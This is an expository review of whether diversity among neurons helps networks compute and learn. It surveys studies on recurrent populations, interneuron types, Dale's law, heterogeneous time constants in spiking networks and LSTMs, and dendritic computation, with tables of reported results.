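An artificial network has less reason to copy the ON–OFF split. In a network of point neurons, ON units compute max(0, x − b) and OFF units compute max(0, −x − b), so they differ only in the sign of a weight. Gradient descent can produce both from the same kind of unit. A retinal cell needs different receptor molecules to reverse its response to light, so the retina has separate ON and OFF cell types. Standard training also doesn't penalize a unit's activity, which removes the reason for the split. The difference between fast and slow cells is a stronger case for diversity, because no choice of weights can set how fast a single point neuron responds.

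### Populations in recurrent networks

Some tasks need no groups of units. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, review networks that sort random patterns into two classes. The connections into the middle layer can stay random, and only the output weights need training. Each middle unit responds to its own random mixture of inputs, which spreads the patterns out and lets a linear output divide them in many ways. But random mixing can also push similar patterns apart, so these networks generalise poorly to new inputs.

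Theorists study recurrent networks (networks with feedback) with simple connections to find out where a single random population fails. In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) combined random connections with a small structured part and found that the range of possible computations grew quickly with the number of dimensions in that part. In *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) kept only the structured part and varied the number of populations separately from the number of dimensions.

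In their simplest case, the connection from unit j to unit i is mᵢnⱼ/N, where N is the number of units and each unit has its own values of m and n. A single shared variable κ then describes the activity of the whole network. If all the units draw their values from one Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero, κ changes according to

τ dκ/dt = −κ + σ g(κ) κ

Here τ is the time constant that all units share, and σ measures how strongly m and n vary together. The gain g(κ) is the average slope of the activation function at the units' current inputs, which determines how much the units respond to a small change in input. Beiran and colleagues used the S-shaped function tanh, whose slope is 1 at zero and close to 0 for large inputs.

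The activity stops changing when κ = 0 or when σg(κ) = 1. Because g falls steadily as κ moves away from zero in either direction, the second condition holds at only one value of κ on each side, and only if σ is greater than 1. The network therefore has at most two stable states. Beiran and colleagues showed that this limit holds no matter how many dimensions the connections have.

A second population can remove the limit. With two populations of equal size, the feedback σg(κ) becomes an average, ½σ₁g₁(κ) + ½σ₂g₂(κ). In one of Beiran and colleagues' examples, σ₁ is −10 and σ₂ is 4.5. Near κ = 0 both gains are 1, so the average is −2.75 and the activity returns to zero. The first population has more widely spread values of m, so its inputs grow faster as κ increases. Its units soon saturate and almost stop responding, so the second population's positive feedback outweighs the first's negative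 feedback. The network therefore has three stable states, one at zero and one on either side.

With enough populations, a network of this kind can approximate any dynamical system that has as many variables as the connections have dimensions. In practice, more populations don't always help. When Beiran and colleagues used such a network to imitate a standard model of an electrical oscillator, 15 populations reproduced its cycle with some errors in shape and frequency. Using 35 improved the fit in theory, but not necessarily in simulations with 2,000 units per population, because random sampling errors also grew.

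The same mechanism lets an outside signal switch a network from one computation to another. Suppose a network receives two stimuli, A and B, and a context cue indicates which one it should report. With a single population, the cue can change the gain, but this scales the effects of A and B equally, so their relative influence on the output stays the same. With two populations, the cue can push one into the range where it barely responds and leave the other active. If the output weights match A's input weights in one population and B's in the other, the network will report A in one context and B in the other.

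Alexis Dubreuil, Adrian Valente and colleagues tested which tasks need more than one population of units in *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics* (2022). They trained recurrent networks on standard laboratory tasks, fitted a single Gaussian distribution to the trained connections, and built new networks with connections drawn at random from it. The new networks could still judge a noisy stimulus or compare two stimuli separated by a delay. They failed when the correct response to the same stimulus depended on context, unless the researchers drew the connections from at least two populations.

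Such populations can be hard to see in recordings. Ostojic and Fusi describe feedforward networks that learn the context task in one of two ways, depending on their initial weights. If the output weights start large, training changes little besides those weights, and each unit keeps responding to a random mixture of A and B. The two populations then show up only in how each unit's input weights relate to its output weights. If the output weights start small, the units specialise in A or B.

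The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a survey of the mouse cortex by Lorenzo Posani, Stefano Fusi and colleagues. They analysed activity recorded from 43 regions while mice turned a wheel to centre an image. Outside the primary sensory areas, neurons within a region did not fall into groups with similar responses. This is evidence against distinct functional classes, at least in this task, but it does not rule out populations that differ in their wiring.

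The context task clearly requires a division of labour within the network, but it doesn't show that a network needs different kinds of units. Every unit in these models has the same activation function and time constant, and the populations differ only in the statistics of their weights. By this definition, the memory network that John Hopfield proposed in 1982 can have up to 2ᴿ populations when it stores R patterns, or up to 1,024 populations of otherwise identical units when it stores ten.

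### Inhibitory types in the cortex

The cortex has two large classes of inhibitory neuron that biologists name after marker proteins, parvalbumin (PV) and somatostatin (SST). PV cells mostly inhibit pyramidal cells near the cell body, while SST cells mostly inhibit their dendrites. When a pyramidal cell fires several spikes in quick succession, its signals to PV cells weaken and those to SST cells grow stronger.

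Keijser and Sprekeler (2022), in *Optimizing interneuron circuits for compartment-specific feedback inhibition*, tested whether both differences could follow from a single goal. Their simulated pyramidal cells had a cell body and a dendrite, each with its own varying excitatory input. The inhibitory units had to match the excitation in each compartment, although they received only the pyramidal cells' spikes. Gradient descent adjusted the connection strengths and the synapses' short-term plasticity (their response to rapid spikes).

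The task is hard because a pyramidal cell's output mixes the two inputs. Input to the cell body makes the cell fire more often, while input to the dendrite turns single spikes into bursts. A unit whose incoming synapses weaken during a burst responds mainly to the first spike of the burst, so it tracks the input to the cell body. A unit whose incoming synapses strengthen during a burst responds mainly to bursts, so it tracks the input to the dendrite.

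The inhibitory units began as one group and split into two. One group targeted cell bodies, and the second of two rapid spikes from its units had on average 0.73 times the effect of the first. The other group targeted dendrites, and the second spike had on average 1.45 times the effect of the first. The correlation between excitation and inhibition rose from 0.49 to 0.79 in the cell body and from 0.08 to 0.63 in the dendrite. Networks without short-term plasticity did not match inhibition to excitation in the dendrite.

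These groups differ in their short-term plasticity, whereas the populations in the recurrent models differ only in their weights. A closer test of diversity would compare these groups with inhibitory units that all have the same kind of short-term plasticity, rather than with units that have none. Other electrical differences gave the model no such benefit. In exploratory simulations, optimising the units' time constants brought no further improvement.

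The split also depended on the conditions. As the inputs to the cell body and the dendrite became more alike, the two groups merged into a continuum. High background activity also blurred the line between the groups, because the network could then cancel misplaced inhibition by reducing the activity of other inhibitory units. When each inhibitory unit could inhibit different pyramidal cells with different strengths, some units did not specialise into either group, and the match between excitation and inhibition did not improve.

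Keijser and Sprekeler also assigned each unit to one compartment before training. These networks performed as well as those in which the split emerged during training, even in conditions that would otherwise have produced a continuum. In this model, genetically fixing the two types in advance would therefore not hurt performance, and the circuit would not need to develop them through learning. Real PV and SST cells do acquire their identities early, and they reach the embryonic cortex by different routes before joining a working circuit.

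In this model, diversity among inhibitory cells solves a problem that pyramidal cells create by sending two messages in one train of spikes. The inhibitory cells need different synapses to separate the messages. A network of point neurons does not have this problem. Keijser and Sprekeler acknowledge that PV and SST cells may have evolved for some other function, such as controlling learning.

### Separate excitatory and inhibitory units

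Standard artificial networks do not separate excitatory units from inhibitory ones, which is the most basic division among neurons. Imposing that division, known as Dale's law or Dale's principle, does not reduce what a network can represent. A designer can replace any unit that has both positive and negative outgoing weights with two units that receive the same inputs, one excitatory and one inhibitory. If the units' outputs are never negative, this at most doubles the number of units.

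Imposing the rule on an ordinary network without other changes makes learning harder. Suppose a unit receives inputs from 1,000 others, all with an activity of 1 and weights of size w. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel and the total is typically around 32w. If 800 of the inputs are excitatory and 200 inhibitory, the total is 600w. Every unit in the next layer receives this same large total, which swamps the differences between inputs that the network should learn from. Making the inhibitory weights four times as strong restores the balance on average, but gives each inhibitory unit an outsized influence.

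Jonathan Cornford and colleagues found a better arrangement in *Learning to live with Dale's principle* (2021). They gave each layer a separate set of inhibitory units, modelled on the brain's feedforward inhibition, and chose the starting weights so that inhibition centred and rescaled the layer's activity. Standard networks often do this with an explicit normalisation step. The team also rescaled the updates to the inhibitory units' weights to correct for their larger effect on the output. With both changes, the networks learned as well as standard ones.

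Pingsheng Li, Cornford and colleagues extended the design to recurrent networks in *Learning better with Dale's law* (2023). They traced the simple approach's trouble mainly to its starting connections, which amplify some patterns of activity much more than others, rather than to the restriction on signs. Their networks also performed well, but "better" in the title means better than simpler ways of imposing Dale's principle. Both papers make artificial networks more useful as models of the brain, but neither shows a general advantage over networks that ignore the principle.

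### Mixed and task-specific units

Engineers can also vary the function that units compute. In *Neuronal diversity can improve machine learning for physics and beyond* (2023), Anshul Choudhary and colleagues let units learn their own activation functions, represented by small sub-networks. The functions soon diverged, and the mixed networks outperformed homogeneous ones at classifying handwritten digits, forecasting an oscillator, and learning the motion of stars and a pendulum. This is more direct evidence for mixtures than the retinal or cortical models provide. However, the tasks are small, and learning the activation functions adds a round of optimisation that networks with fixed functions don't get.

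A related group of researchers instead looks for the best single unit for each task. In *TNLearn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present software that automates formula searches like the one in *NeuronSeek*, again with one formula per network. They argue that no neuron can be best for every task, and that networks built this way should outperform ordinary ones "with the same structure". But two networks with the same structure can have different numbers of parameters, since a more complicated formula may have several weights for each input.

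Pei and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of Wang and colleagues, tested this approach on 16 small tabular datasets. Their networks beat ordinary ones on 14 of them, but on 15 of the 16 the ordinary network had less than half as many parameters. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, for example, the error fell from 0.0250 to 0.0065 while the number of parameters rose from 353 to 993. The two networks were the same size, at 250 parameters each, only in the task of telling oranges from grapefruit. There, the new units raised accuracy from 91.1% to 93.4%, which is encouraging but comes from a single dataset and very small networks.

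Pei and colleagues also modified standard image-recognition networks by replacing the first layer in each block with units based on the formula x + sin x. The accuracy of ResNet18, a widely used design, rose from 94.2% to 94.6% on a dataset with ten categories of image, and from 73.9% to 75.8% on one with a hundred. The modified networks contain two kinds of unit because the other layers keep their original units. But the modified layers have separate weights for x and sin x, and the researchers do not report results for a network built entirely from the new units. The gain could therefore come from the extra weights or from a better unit, rather than from the mixture.

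Pei and colleagues also prove that their units can approximate any continuous function of one variable to any accuracy with a fixed number of parameters of fixed size. The construction repeats the same small block a different number of times for each part of the input range, so greater accuracy requires more computation instead of more parameters. The numbers of repetitions also encode the function, so the network still needs that information in another form. Like Cybenko's theorem, the proof covers only what the units can represent.

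### When separate types are worth having

In *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems*, Artis, Akarca and Achterberg (2026) model neurons, workers and computers as agents with different skills that must jointly meet a demand. They argue that as any such system improves, its agents become more varied, up to a limit that depends on the variety of the demand. All three work at Callosum, a London company, and they use the principle to argue for more varied hardware in AI computing.

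Their model gives each agent a core talent and a spread of skill around it, so a varied demand favours different specialists. In a neural network, learned weights can supply much of that specialisation, as they do in the context task. Built-in types are more likely to help when the task requires something weights cannot easily provide, such as separating bursts from single spikes. They may also help when physical cells must limit their spikes, or when a circuit has to work before it has learned. Few of these conditions apply to a standard artificial network that processes static inputs. Built-in types are more likely to help with tasks that unfold over time, because a unit's speed affects what it can remember.

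## Do networks learn better when their units run at different speeds?

The simplest unit with a speed of its own is the leaky integrator. Its internal state u rises when input arrives and drains away when the input stops:

τ du/dt = −u + I(t)

Here I(t) is the total weighted input at time t, and τ is the time constant. If a brief pulse raises u to 1 and no further input follows, the solution is u(t) = e^(−t/τ). Two units with time constants of 10 and 100 milliseconds (ms) then hold these fractions of their initial response:

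| Time since the pulse | τ = 10 ms | τ = 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 0.607 | 0.951 |
| 10 ms | 0.368 | 0.905 |
| 50 ms | 0.007 | 0.607 |
| 100 ms | 0.00005 | 0.368 |

Suppose a readout has to judge from one of these values how long ago the pulse arrived, and noise in each unit hides differences smaller than 0.1. The fast unit can separate a delay of 5 ms from one of 10 ms, because its response falls by 0.24 between them, but by 50 ms its response is almost zero. The slow unit cannot separate 5 ms from 10 ms, because its response falls by only 0.05, but it can separate 50 ms from 100 ms, where its response falls by 0.24. A larger weight on either unit would not help, because it would amplify the noise along with the response. A network with both units can judge both short and long delays.

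A mixture of speeds should therefore help when the timing of the input carries information, and make little difference when it doesn't.

### Training networks with mixed time constants

In *Neural heterogeneity promotes robust learning*, Perez-Nieves, Leung and colleagues (2021) tested this on spiking neural networks, whose units send spikes as neurons do. Unlike Golmohammadi and colleagues, they trained all the weights, so units that started out uniform could become different.

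The researchers used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are leaky integrators that emit a spike when their voltage crosses a threshold and then reset. Each neuron had one time constant for its voltage and another for the current that incoming spikes produce. A spike is a sudden jump, so it has no useful slope for gradient descent. The researchers kept the jump when running the network but used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve to calculate the updates.

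Each network had one layer of 128 neurons with feedback connections, followed by a readout. The time constants started either identical or spread at random around averages of 20 ms for the voltage and 10 ms for the current. Training then changed either the weights alone or both the weights and the time constants, for four conditions in total.

Two of the five datasets came from still images and had little temporal structure: handwritten digits seen by a moving sensor (N-MNIST) and pictures of clothing (F-MNIST). A third contained hand gestures (DVS128). The other two contained speech, which a model of the inner ear and the cells behind it had converted into spikes. According to *Combining Convolution and Delay Learning in Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), the spoken digits (SHD) comprise 10,420 recordings in English and German, and the speech commands (SSC) comprise 105,829 recordings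 of 35 words. The four conditions produced these test accuracies, in per cent:

| Initial time constants | Training changed | N-MNIST | F-MNIST | DVS128 | SHD | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Weights | 97.4 | 80.1 | 76.9 | 71.7 | 49.7 |
| Varied | Weights | 97.5 | 87.9 | 79.5 | 73.7 | 53.7 |
| Identical | Weights and time constants | 96.6 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 56.6 |
| Varied | Weights and time constants | 97.3 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 81.7 | 60.1 |

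The gains mostly follow the expected pattern. Accuracy rose by 10 or 11 percentage points on the speech datasets and not at all on N-MNIST. On the gesture dataset, the varied networks were better at telling clockwise movements from anticlockwise ones, which cover the same space in a different order. The clothing dataset is an exception, but results there differed much more from run to run for networks with identical initial time constants (±7.4 points) than for varied ones (±0.1). Variety seems to have helped there by preventing bad training runs rather than by supplying information about timing.

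On spoken digits, a random spread of fixed time constants added only two points. Most of the gain came from letting each neuron learn its own values. Training might simply have found a better speed for the whole network, so Perez-Nieves and colleagues searched for the best shared time constants for this dataset and used them in the uniform network. They also found that time constants that started identical spread apart during training and ended with much the same distribution as those that started varied.

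Extra parameters cannot explain the gain either. Each neuron in the spoken-digit network has more than 800 incoming weights, and the varied version adds only two parameters per neuron, which raises the total by 0.23%.

A more recent experiment on still images also found little benefit. Kubo, Modi and Patel (2026), in *Heterogeneous Time Constants Improve Stability in Equilibrium Propagation*, used a training method in which a network settles into a stable state, is nudged towards the right answer, and changes its weights according to how the state shifts. They made 1,024 hidden units settle at different speeds. Accuracy on handwritten digits stayed at about 98.4%, and on two harder image datasets it rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. The evidence that different speeds improve stability is mixed, since results varied less between runs on one of the harder datasets but not clearly on the other.

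### Unfamiliar speeds and badly chosen settings

People can understand speech at many speeds. To imitate part of this ability, Perez-Nieves and colleagues stretched or compressed the spike times of the spoken digits and trained networks on a range of speeds similar to that of human speech. The varied networks matched or beat the uniform ones at every speed, including speeds outside the training range. On digits slowed by a factor of nearly four, they reached 47% accuracy, around 7% higher than the uniform network, while guessing would give 5%. Starting with varied time constants was enough for this benefit. Training the time constants raised the best accuracy but did not help further with unfamiliar speeds.

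Next, the researchers chose the settings that worked best at normal speed, then trained and tested networks at other speeds with the same settings. They trained only the weights, because trainable time constants would have cancelled out the change of speed. Uniform networks did worse the further the speed was from normal, especially on slow speech. Networks with a wide spread of time constants did well at every speed, though the spread slightly reduced their accuracy at normal speed. Giving 5% of the neurons the longest time constant, 100 ms, and leaving the rest identical produced intermediate results, so a few slow neurons provide only part of the benefit.

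The birdsong experiment used a different learning method, FORCE, which corrects a network's feedback connections while the network runs. The network had to reproduce a recording of a zebra finch's call. Results with FORCE depend heavily on two settings, the strength of the fixed random connections and the strength of the learned ones. Perez-Nieves and colleagues tuned both for 1,000 neurons and then changed the size of the network. Uniform networks made large errors, and in the largest ones the neurons fired at close to their maximum rate, which prevented learning. Networks with two time constants, 20 and 100 ms, worked at more sizes, and those with a continuous spread made small errors at every size tested. FORCE does not change time constants, so the spread helped without being learned.

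All these tests measure tolerance of poor tuning or unfamiliar speeds, not resistance to noise or damage. That tolerance is useful in practice because searching for good settings can take much of the computing time spent developing a model. It may also help animals, which cannot restart their development with a better time constant if their surroundings change.

### Do the learned time constants resemble those of brains?

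In the trained networks, most time constants were short and a few were much longer. Perez-Nieves and colleagues found similarly shaped distributions in published recordings of 172 cells from the mouse auditory brainstem, 164 from the mouse visual cortex and 236 from the human temporal cortex. They think brains probably exploit this variety, but do not rule out that it is a by-product of noisy development.

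The resemblance is weak evidence that evolution or learning tuned the brain's time constants. Many quantities that cannot fall below zero have skewed distributions like this, whatever produces them. The exact distributions also differed between tasks and between brain regions, and nobody knows which tasks should match which regions. In the recordings, each cell type had its own typical distribution, but the model had only one type of neuron.

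### Diversity as a substitute for size

A larger uniform network can match a smaller varied one. Benjamin Cramer and colleagues, who created the speech datasets, reached 83.2% accuracy on the spoken digits with 1,024 uniform neurons and artificially enlarged training data. Perez-Nieves and colleagues later reached 82.7% with 128 varied neurons, without enlarging the data.

In this comparison, diversity lets a network reach about the same accuracy with an eighth of the neurons. The number of connections falls by an even larger factor, because the number of feedback weights grows with the square of the number of neurons. A fully connected network with 700 inputs and 20 outputs needs about 109,000 weights if it has 128 neurons and about 1.8 million if it has 1,024. Varying the time constants of the smaller network adds only a few hundred parameters.

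This saves neurons rather than adding a new ability. The saving would matter greatly to an animal that has to grow and feed its neurons, or to an engineer fitting a network onto a small chip. A designer who can use the larger network may gain little from variety. Perez-Nieves and colleagues say they used small networks partly because large uniform ones can come close to the maximum score on these tasks, which hides differences between designs. The eight-to-one ratio also comes from a single dataset and from two studies that differed in more than network size.

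### When feedback does the same job

Feedback helps explain why a larger network can make up for a lack of variety in its units' speeds. Suppose a leaky unit sends its output back to itself with weight w. Without other input, its equation becomes τ du/dt = −u + wu, so its state decays with an effective time constant of τ/(1 − w). A unit with a time constant of 10 ms and a feedback weight of 0.9 behaves like one with a time constant of 100 ms. Loops through several units can have similar effects, and a larger network has more units available to form them.

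Abulikemu, Suckling and Mamalakis (2026), in *Intrinsic timescale placement shapes temporal computation and learning in recurrent networks*, measured how much of the advantage feedback removes. Their networks of 64 non-spiking units had to recover two signals from noisy mixtures. Uniform networks learned one shared time constant, and varied networks learned one for each unit. On the score they used, 0 is the performance of a system without memory and 1 is a reference value calculated for the task. When one signal changed 16 times as slowly as the other, the results were:

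| Feedback connections | Score of uniform network | Advantage of varied network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.257 |
| Fixed | 0.934 | 0.029 |
| Trained | 0.994 | 0.002 |

With feedback, the units of the uniform networks began to respond at different speeds even though they shared a time constant. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which required the network to recall earlier inputs.

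Yet the spiking networks of Perez-Nieves and colleagues also had trained feedback, and varied time constants still improved their results on speech by 10 points. The results may differ partly because the uniform network in the newer experiment scored 0.994, which left almost no room for improvement. Spiking also makes it harder to build a memory from feedback. In *Temporal dendritic heterogeneity incorporated with spiking neural networks for learning multi-timescale dynamics*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that the reset after each spike erases what a neuron's voltage had stored and weakens the training signal that would teach the network to use earlier inputs.

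Even with feedback, it can matter which unit gets which time constant. Abulikemu and colleagues reassigned the same set of time constants among a network's units without changing the connections. Networks with fixed feedback did better on memory and decision tasks when the slowest units were those that took part most strongly in the network's slow patterns of activity. The benefit generally grew as the tasks required longer memories. When the feedback connections could learn, learning partly made up for a poor arrangement, but networks with a good arrangement still had a head start. Tests that assign time constants at random may therefore underestimate the benefit of varied time constants that are well placed.

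### Several speeds within one neuron

Zheng and colleagues varied speeds within individual neurons. Their units had several dendritic branches, each with its own learned time constant, and they divided the incoming connections among the branches so that the number of weights barely changed.

One test of neurons with two branches gives a network a slow signal, with a low or high firing rate, and then a series of faster ones. After each fast signal, the network must report whether exactly one of two signals, the slow one or the latest fast one, had a high rate. This is the XOR problem spread over time. A neuron with a short memory loses the slow signal, while one with a long memory cannot follow the fast signals. A single layer of ordinary spiking neurons scored well below 75%. Neurons with two branches performed much better, particularly when one branch started out slow and the other fast.

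But single-branch neurons also solved the problem, with about 99% accuracy, once the researchers added either a second layer or feedback connections. Some neurons then tracked the slow signal and others the fast ones, and the connections combined the two. On the speech datasets, ordinary networks also gained more from a second layer or feedback than from extra neurons in a single layer. More branches helped too, but the improvement levelled off, especially in deeper networks. Variety within neurons and connections between them can therefore partly substitute for each other.

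### Thresholds, currents and delays

Variety in other properties has had less consistent effects. Perez-Nieves and colleagues found that varying the firing threshold and the voltage to which a neuron resets made no appreciable difference. In their model, changing these values is almost the same as rescaling the voltage. For example, doubling a neuron's threshold has much the same effect as halving its incoming weights, which training can do anyway.

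Varied thresholds matter more when the internal weights are fixed. In *Neural heterogeneity controls computations in spiking neural networks*, Gast, Solla and Kennedy (2024) gave networks a brief pulse and trained only a readout to turn the resulting activity into a target signal. Networks with more varied thresholds did this better. In uniform networks, many neurons fired and recovered together, and they could not contribute to the output while recovering.

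Variety had the opposite effect on memory for location. Gast and colleagues arranged 2,000 neurons in a ring and stimulated one section, which had to keep firing to mark the place. The activity stayed in place when the neurons had nearly identical thresholds. More varied thresholds made it spread around the ring, and the network lost the location unless the stimulated section was narrow. A brain might therefore work best with uniform neurons in some circuits and varied ones in others.

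Zhang and Cui (2025), in *Neural heterogeneity as a unifying mechanism for efficient learning*, varied three other properties: the constant current into each neuron, the strength of its coupling to the network, and how fully it reset. With all three varied, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 69.5% on spoken digits and from 44.0% to 49.2% on speech commands. Varying the current alone produced most of the gain. But a neuron's constant current has much the same effect as a point neuron's bias, and ordinary networks learn a separate bias for every unit. The best result on spoken digits was also below the 71.7% that Perez-Nieves and colleagues got from a uniform network of simpler neurons.

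Whether variety helps can depend on the shape of its distribution. Nath and Yamakou (2026) simulated a network of 50 noisy neurons in *Heterogeneity-enhanced stochastic resonance improves liquid-state computing in delayed spiking neural networks* and found variety "not generically beneficial". The error in forecasting a signal fell more when coupling strengths clustered around two values than when they had a bell-shaped spread. A skewed distribution moved many connections towards strengths at which the network responded poorly. Varied transmission delays could strengthen or weaken the response to a rhythmic input.

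Learned delays are more promising. A delay lets signals sent at different times arrive together, so a neuron can detect a particular sequence. In *Adapting to time*, Habashy, Evans and colleagues (2024) kept all the weights constant and solved a set of simple timing tasks by adapting only delays and time constants. When resources were limited, the networks needed adaptable delays to solve all versions of the tasks.

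### Fixed and flexible speeds in newer spiking networks

Spiking networks have improved greatly since 2021. *Learning Without Clocks* (2026) reports published accuracies of 95–96% on the spoken digits. Varied time constants are only one way to reach high accuracy. *Congestion-Aware Dynamic Axonal Delay for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) lists networks with learned delays that reach 90% to 93% with only 100,000 to 140,000 parameters, and a network without delays that reaches 94.62% with 3.9 million.

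To compare units more directly, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Variant Spiking Neuron from a Unified State-Dynamics Perspective*, put nine kinds of spiking neuron into the same fully connected architecture. Four of them show what fixed variety can and cannot do (accuracies in per cent):

| Unit | Spoken digits | Speech commands | Recall despite distractors | Selective copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
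| Standard leaky integrate-and-fire | 74.73 | 53.98 | 38.93 | 7.17 |
| Varied time constants across dendritic branches | 82.60 | 61.04 | 30.89 | 7.09 |
| Varied time constants across synapses | 88.60 | 66.76 | 85.43 | 7.02 |
| Speed that depends on the input | 88.30 | 70.98 | 99.99 | 93.46 |

On speech, both designs with varied time constants clearly beat the standard neuron. Varied time constants did not help with selective copying, in which a network must store certain items from a sequence and ignore the filler between them. Each unit's time constant is fixed, so its memory of relevant and irrelevant items fades at the same rate.

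The neuron that Yang and colleagues designed has compartments with different decay rates and an internal clock whose speed depends on the current input. A compartment with a time constant of 100 ms holds information as though the constant were 1,000 ms when the clock runs at a tenth of its normal speed, and 10 ms when it runs at ten times its normal speed. This lets the neuron keep an important item and quickly clear an unimportant one. The neuron also changes what it stores and reads out according to the input, so its lead is not due to the clock alone. These mechanisms need their own weights, so networks with the same architecture can still differ in their number of parameters.

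### Timescales in a language model

Standard artificial networks have used units with adjustable memories since the 1990s. In a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, each unit stores a value and multiplies it at every step by a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. If the gate stays at f, the stored value shrinks to 37% of its original size after T = −1/ln f steps, which is about 9.5 steps for a gate of 0.9 and about 100 for a gate of 0.99.

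Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, worked out which mixture of timescales suits language. Earlier studies had found that the statistical dependence between two words declines roughly as a power of the distance t between them, t^(−d). A single unit's memory decays exponentially, which is eventually much faster. But if the units' timescales T follow a skewed distribution called the inverse gamma, with density proportional to T^(−d−1)·e^(−1/T), their average memory after t words is exactly (t + 1)^(−d). With d = 0.56, the mixture retains about 0.26 of its initial response after 10 words and 0.075 after 100, while a single unit with a timescale of 10 words would retain 0.37 and then only 0.00005.

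The researchers fixed the forget-gate biases in the middle layer of a three-layer network so that its 1,150 units followed this distribution, and gave all the units in the first layer short timescales. They then compared the network with a standard LSTM on two small collections of English text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity fell from 61.40 to 59.69 on one collection and from 69.88 to 68.08 on the other, a little under 3% in each case. It fell by almost 7% for words that appeared fewer than 100 times in the training text and hardly changed for the most common words. Switching off the slow units most harmed predictions of rare words, which depend more on distant context.

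The units in the standard LSTM could learn their own timescales, so it was not a uniform network. They had learned a distribution of the predicted shape, though more than 90% of the timescales were shorter than 10 words. Mahto and colleagues therefore showed that a well-chosen mixture of timescales can beat one that a network learns for itself, not that variety beats uniformity. They also chose the value of d by trying several. The smaller collection had only about 930,000 training words, and distant words carry little information about one another, so the network had few examples from which to learn long timescales. With far more text, it might learn a suitable mixture unaided. Transformers, which have since replaced LSTMs in leading language models, can access earlier words directly and so depend less on memories that fade.

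## What do dendrites add to a single unit?

The branches in Zheng and colleagues' neurons retained their inputs for different lengths of time. Dendrites can also combine inputs in ways that a weighted sum cannot, even when timing plays no part. Some neuroscientists conclude that a single neuron does the work of a small network. But whether artificial networks learn better with such units depends heavily on what researchers compare them with.

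### Spikes in the branches

A dendrite is a thin, leaky cable, so a voltage change in one branch fades on its way to the others. This lets each branch respond partly independently to its own inputs. Many synapses on the branches have NMDA receptors, which pass more current once the local voltage has risen. If enough neighbouring synapses are active together, the current raises the voltage, which lets in more current, and the branch produces an NMDA spike.

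A neuron's response can depend on which dendritic branches its active synapses are on. Suppose a neuron has two branches with two synapses each, and a branch spikes only if both its synapses are active. Two active synapses on the same branch cause a spike, but one on each branch does not. A point neuron with equal weights would respond the same way in both cases. Four inputs can be paired on two branches in three ways, so rearranging the synapses allows the branched neuron to compute three different functions.

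In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues found an unusual kind of calcium spike in the dendrites of human neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gidon's team recorded from the cell body and a dendrite at once. The spikes were largest when the stimulus only just reached the threshold, and smaller when it was stronger. If inputs X and Y are each just strong enough to trigger a spike, either one alone causes a large spike and both together cause a small one, so the dendrite computes XOR. Gidon's team demonstrated this operation in a computer model of the neuron, not in a working brain.

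A point neuron cannot compute XOR if its output only rises with its input. It can if its activation function rises and then falls, for example giving 1 for a total input of 1 and 0 for a total of 0 or 2. Three ordinary units can also compute XOR, as in the earlier example with OR, NAND and AND gates. The calcium spike therefore saves a few units but doesn't let a network compute a new function.

### Imitating a neuron with a network

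In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel made the comparison with a network precise by using a two-layer network to imitate the simulated hippocampal cell mentioned earlier. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, the network's hidden units corresponded to the cell's dendritic branches, and its output unit corresponded to the threshold at the cell body.

That network predicted only average firing rates. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained deep networks on a harder target, the individual spikes of a simulated pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. Iyer and colleagues summarise the result as showing that one pyramidal neuron is equivalent to a network with seven hidden layers. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* reports that a simple integrate-and-fire neuron needed just one hidden unit, so the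 method does not make every neuron look complicated.

The result shows that the simulated cell's spikes depend on its inputs in a complicated way, but not that the cell can do whatever a seven-layer network can do. Such a network can learn a vast range of functions, and imitating one neuron takes only one of them. A function can also be hard to imitate without being useful. For example, an encryption program is extremely hard for a network to imitate, but it would not help with recognising a face.

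The number of layers a network needs to approximate a neuron depends on the width researchers allow, the units they use, the amount of training and the accuracy they accept, so it is not a fixed property of the neuron. Even a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough.

A June 2026 preprint, *What can a neuron compute*, addresses usefulness more directly by studying tasks that a single cortical neuron can perform. For harder tasks, the neuron used NMDA receptors and other voltage-dependent mechanisms throughout its dendrites. Performance fell markedly without these mechanisms or the branching structure, which is better evidence that the neuron uses its dendrites. An engineer would still want to know whether point neurons with the same total number of weights do as well.

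### Human and rat neurons

Ido Aizenbud, Daniela Yoeli and colleagues used imitation to compare 12 human and 12 rat cortical neurons in a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They simulated each cell for 12,000 runs of ten seconds with random inputs, according to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, and trained a network with three layers of 128 units to predict the output. The neuron's complexity score rises as the network's predictions get worse:

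score = ½ log₁₀[1000(1 − AUC)]

Here AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher rating to a moment when the neuron fired than to one when it did not. An AUC of 0.9 gives a score of 1, and an AUC of 0.999 gives a score of 0.

In the team's published data, *FCI neuron TCNs*, the rat neurons score between 0.19 and 0.25 and the human neurons between 0.31 and 0.43, but the three-layer network imitated all 24 cells well. It ranked about 2 to 3 in every thousand pairs of moments wrongly for the rat neurons and 4 to 7 for the human ones. The score uses a logarithm, which turns the small difference between these error rates into a large difference in score. Even error rates this small can blur the timing of spikes, though, because the neurons fired only about once a second in the test.

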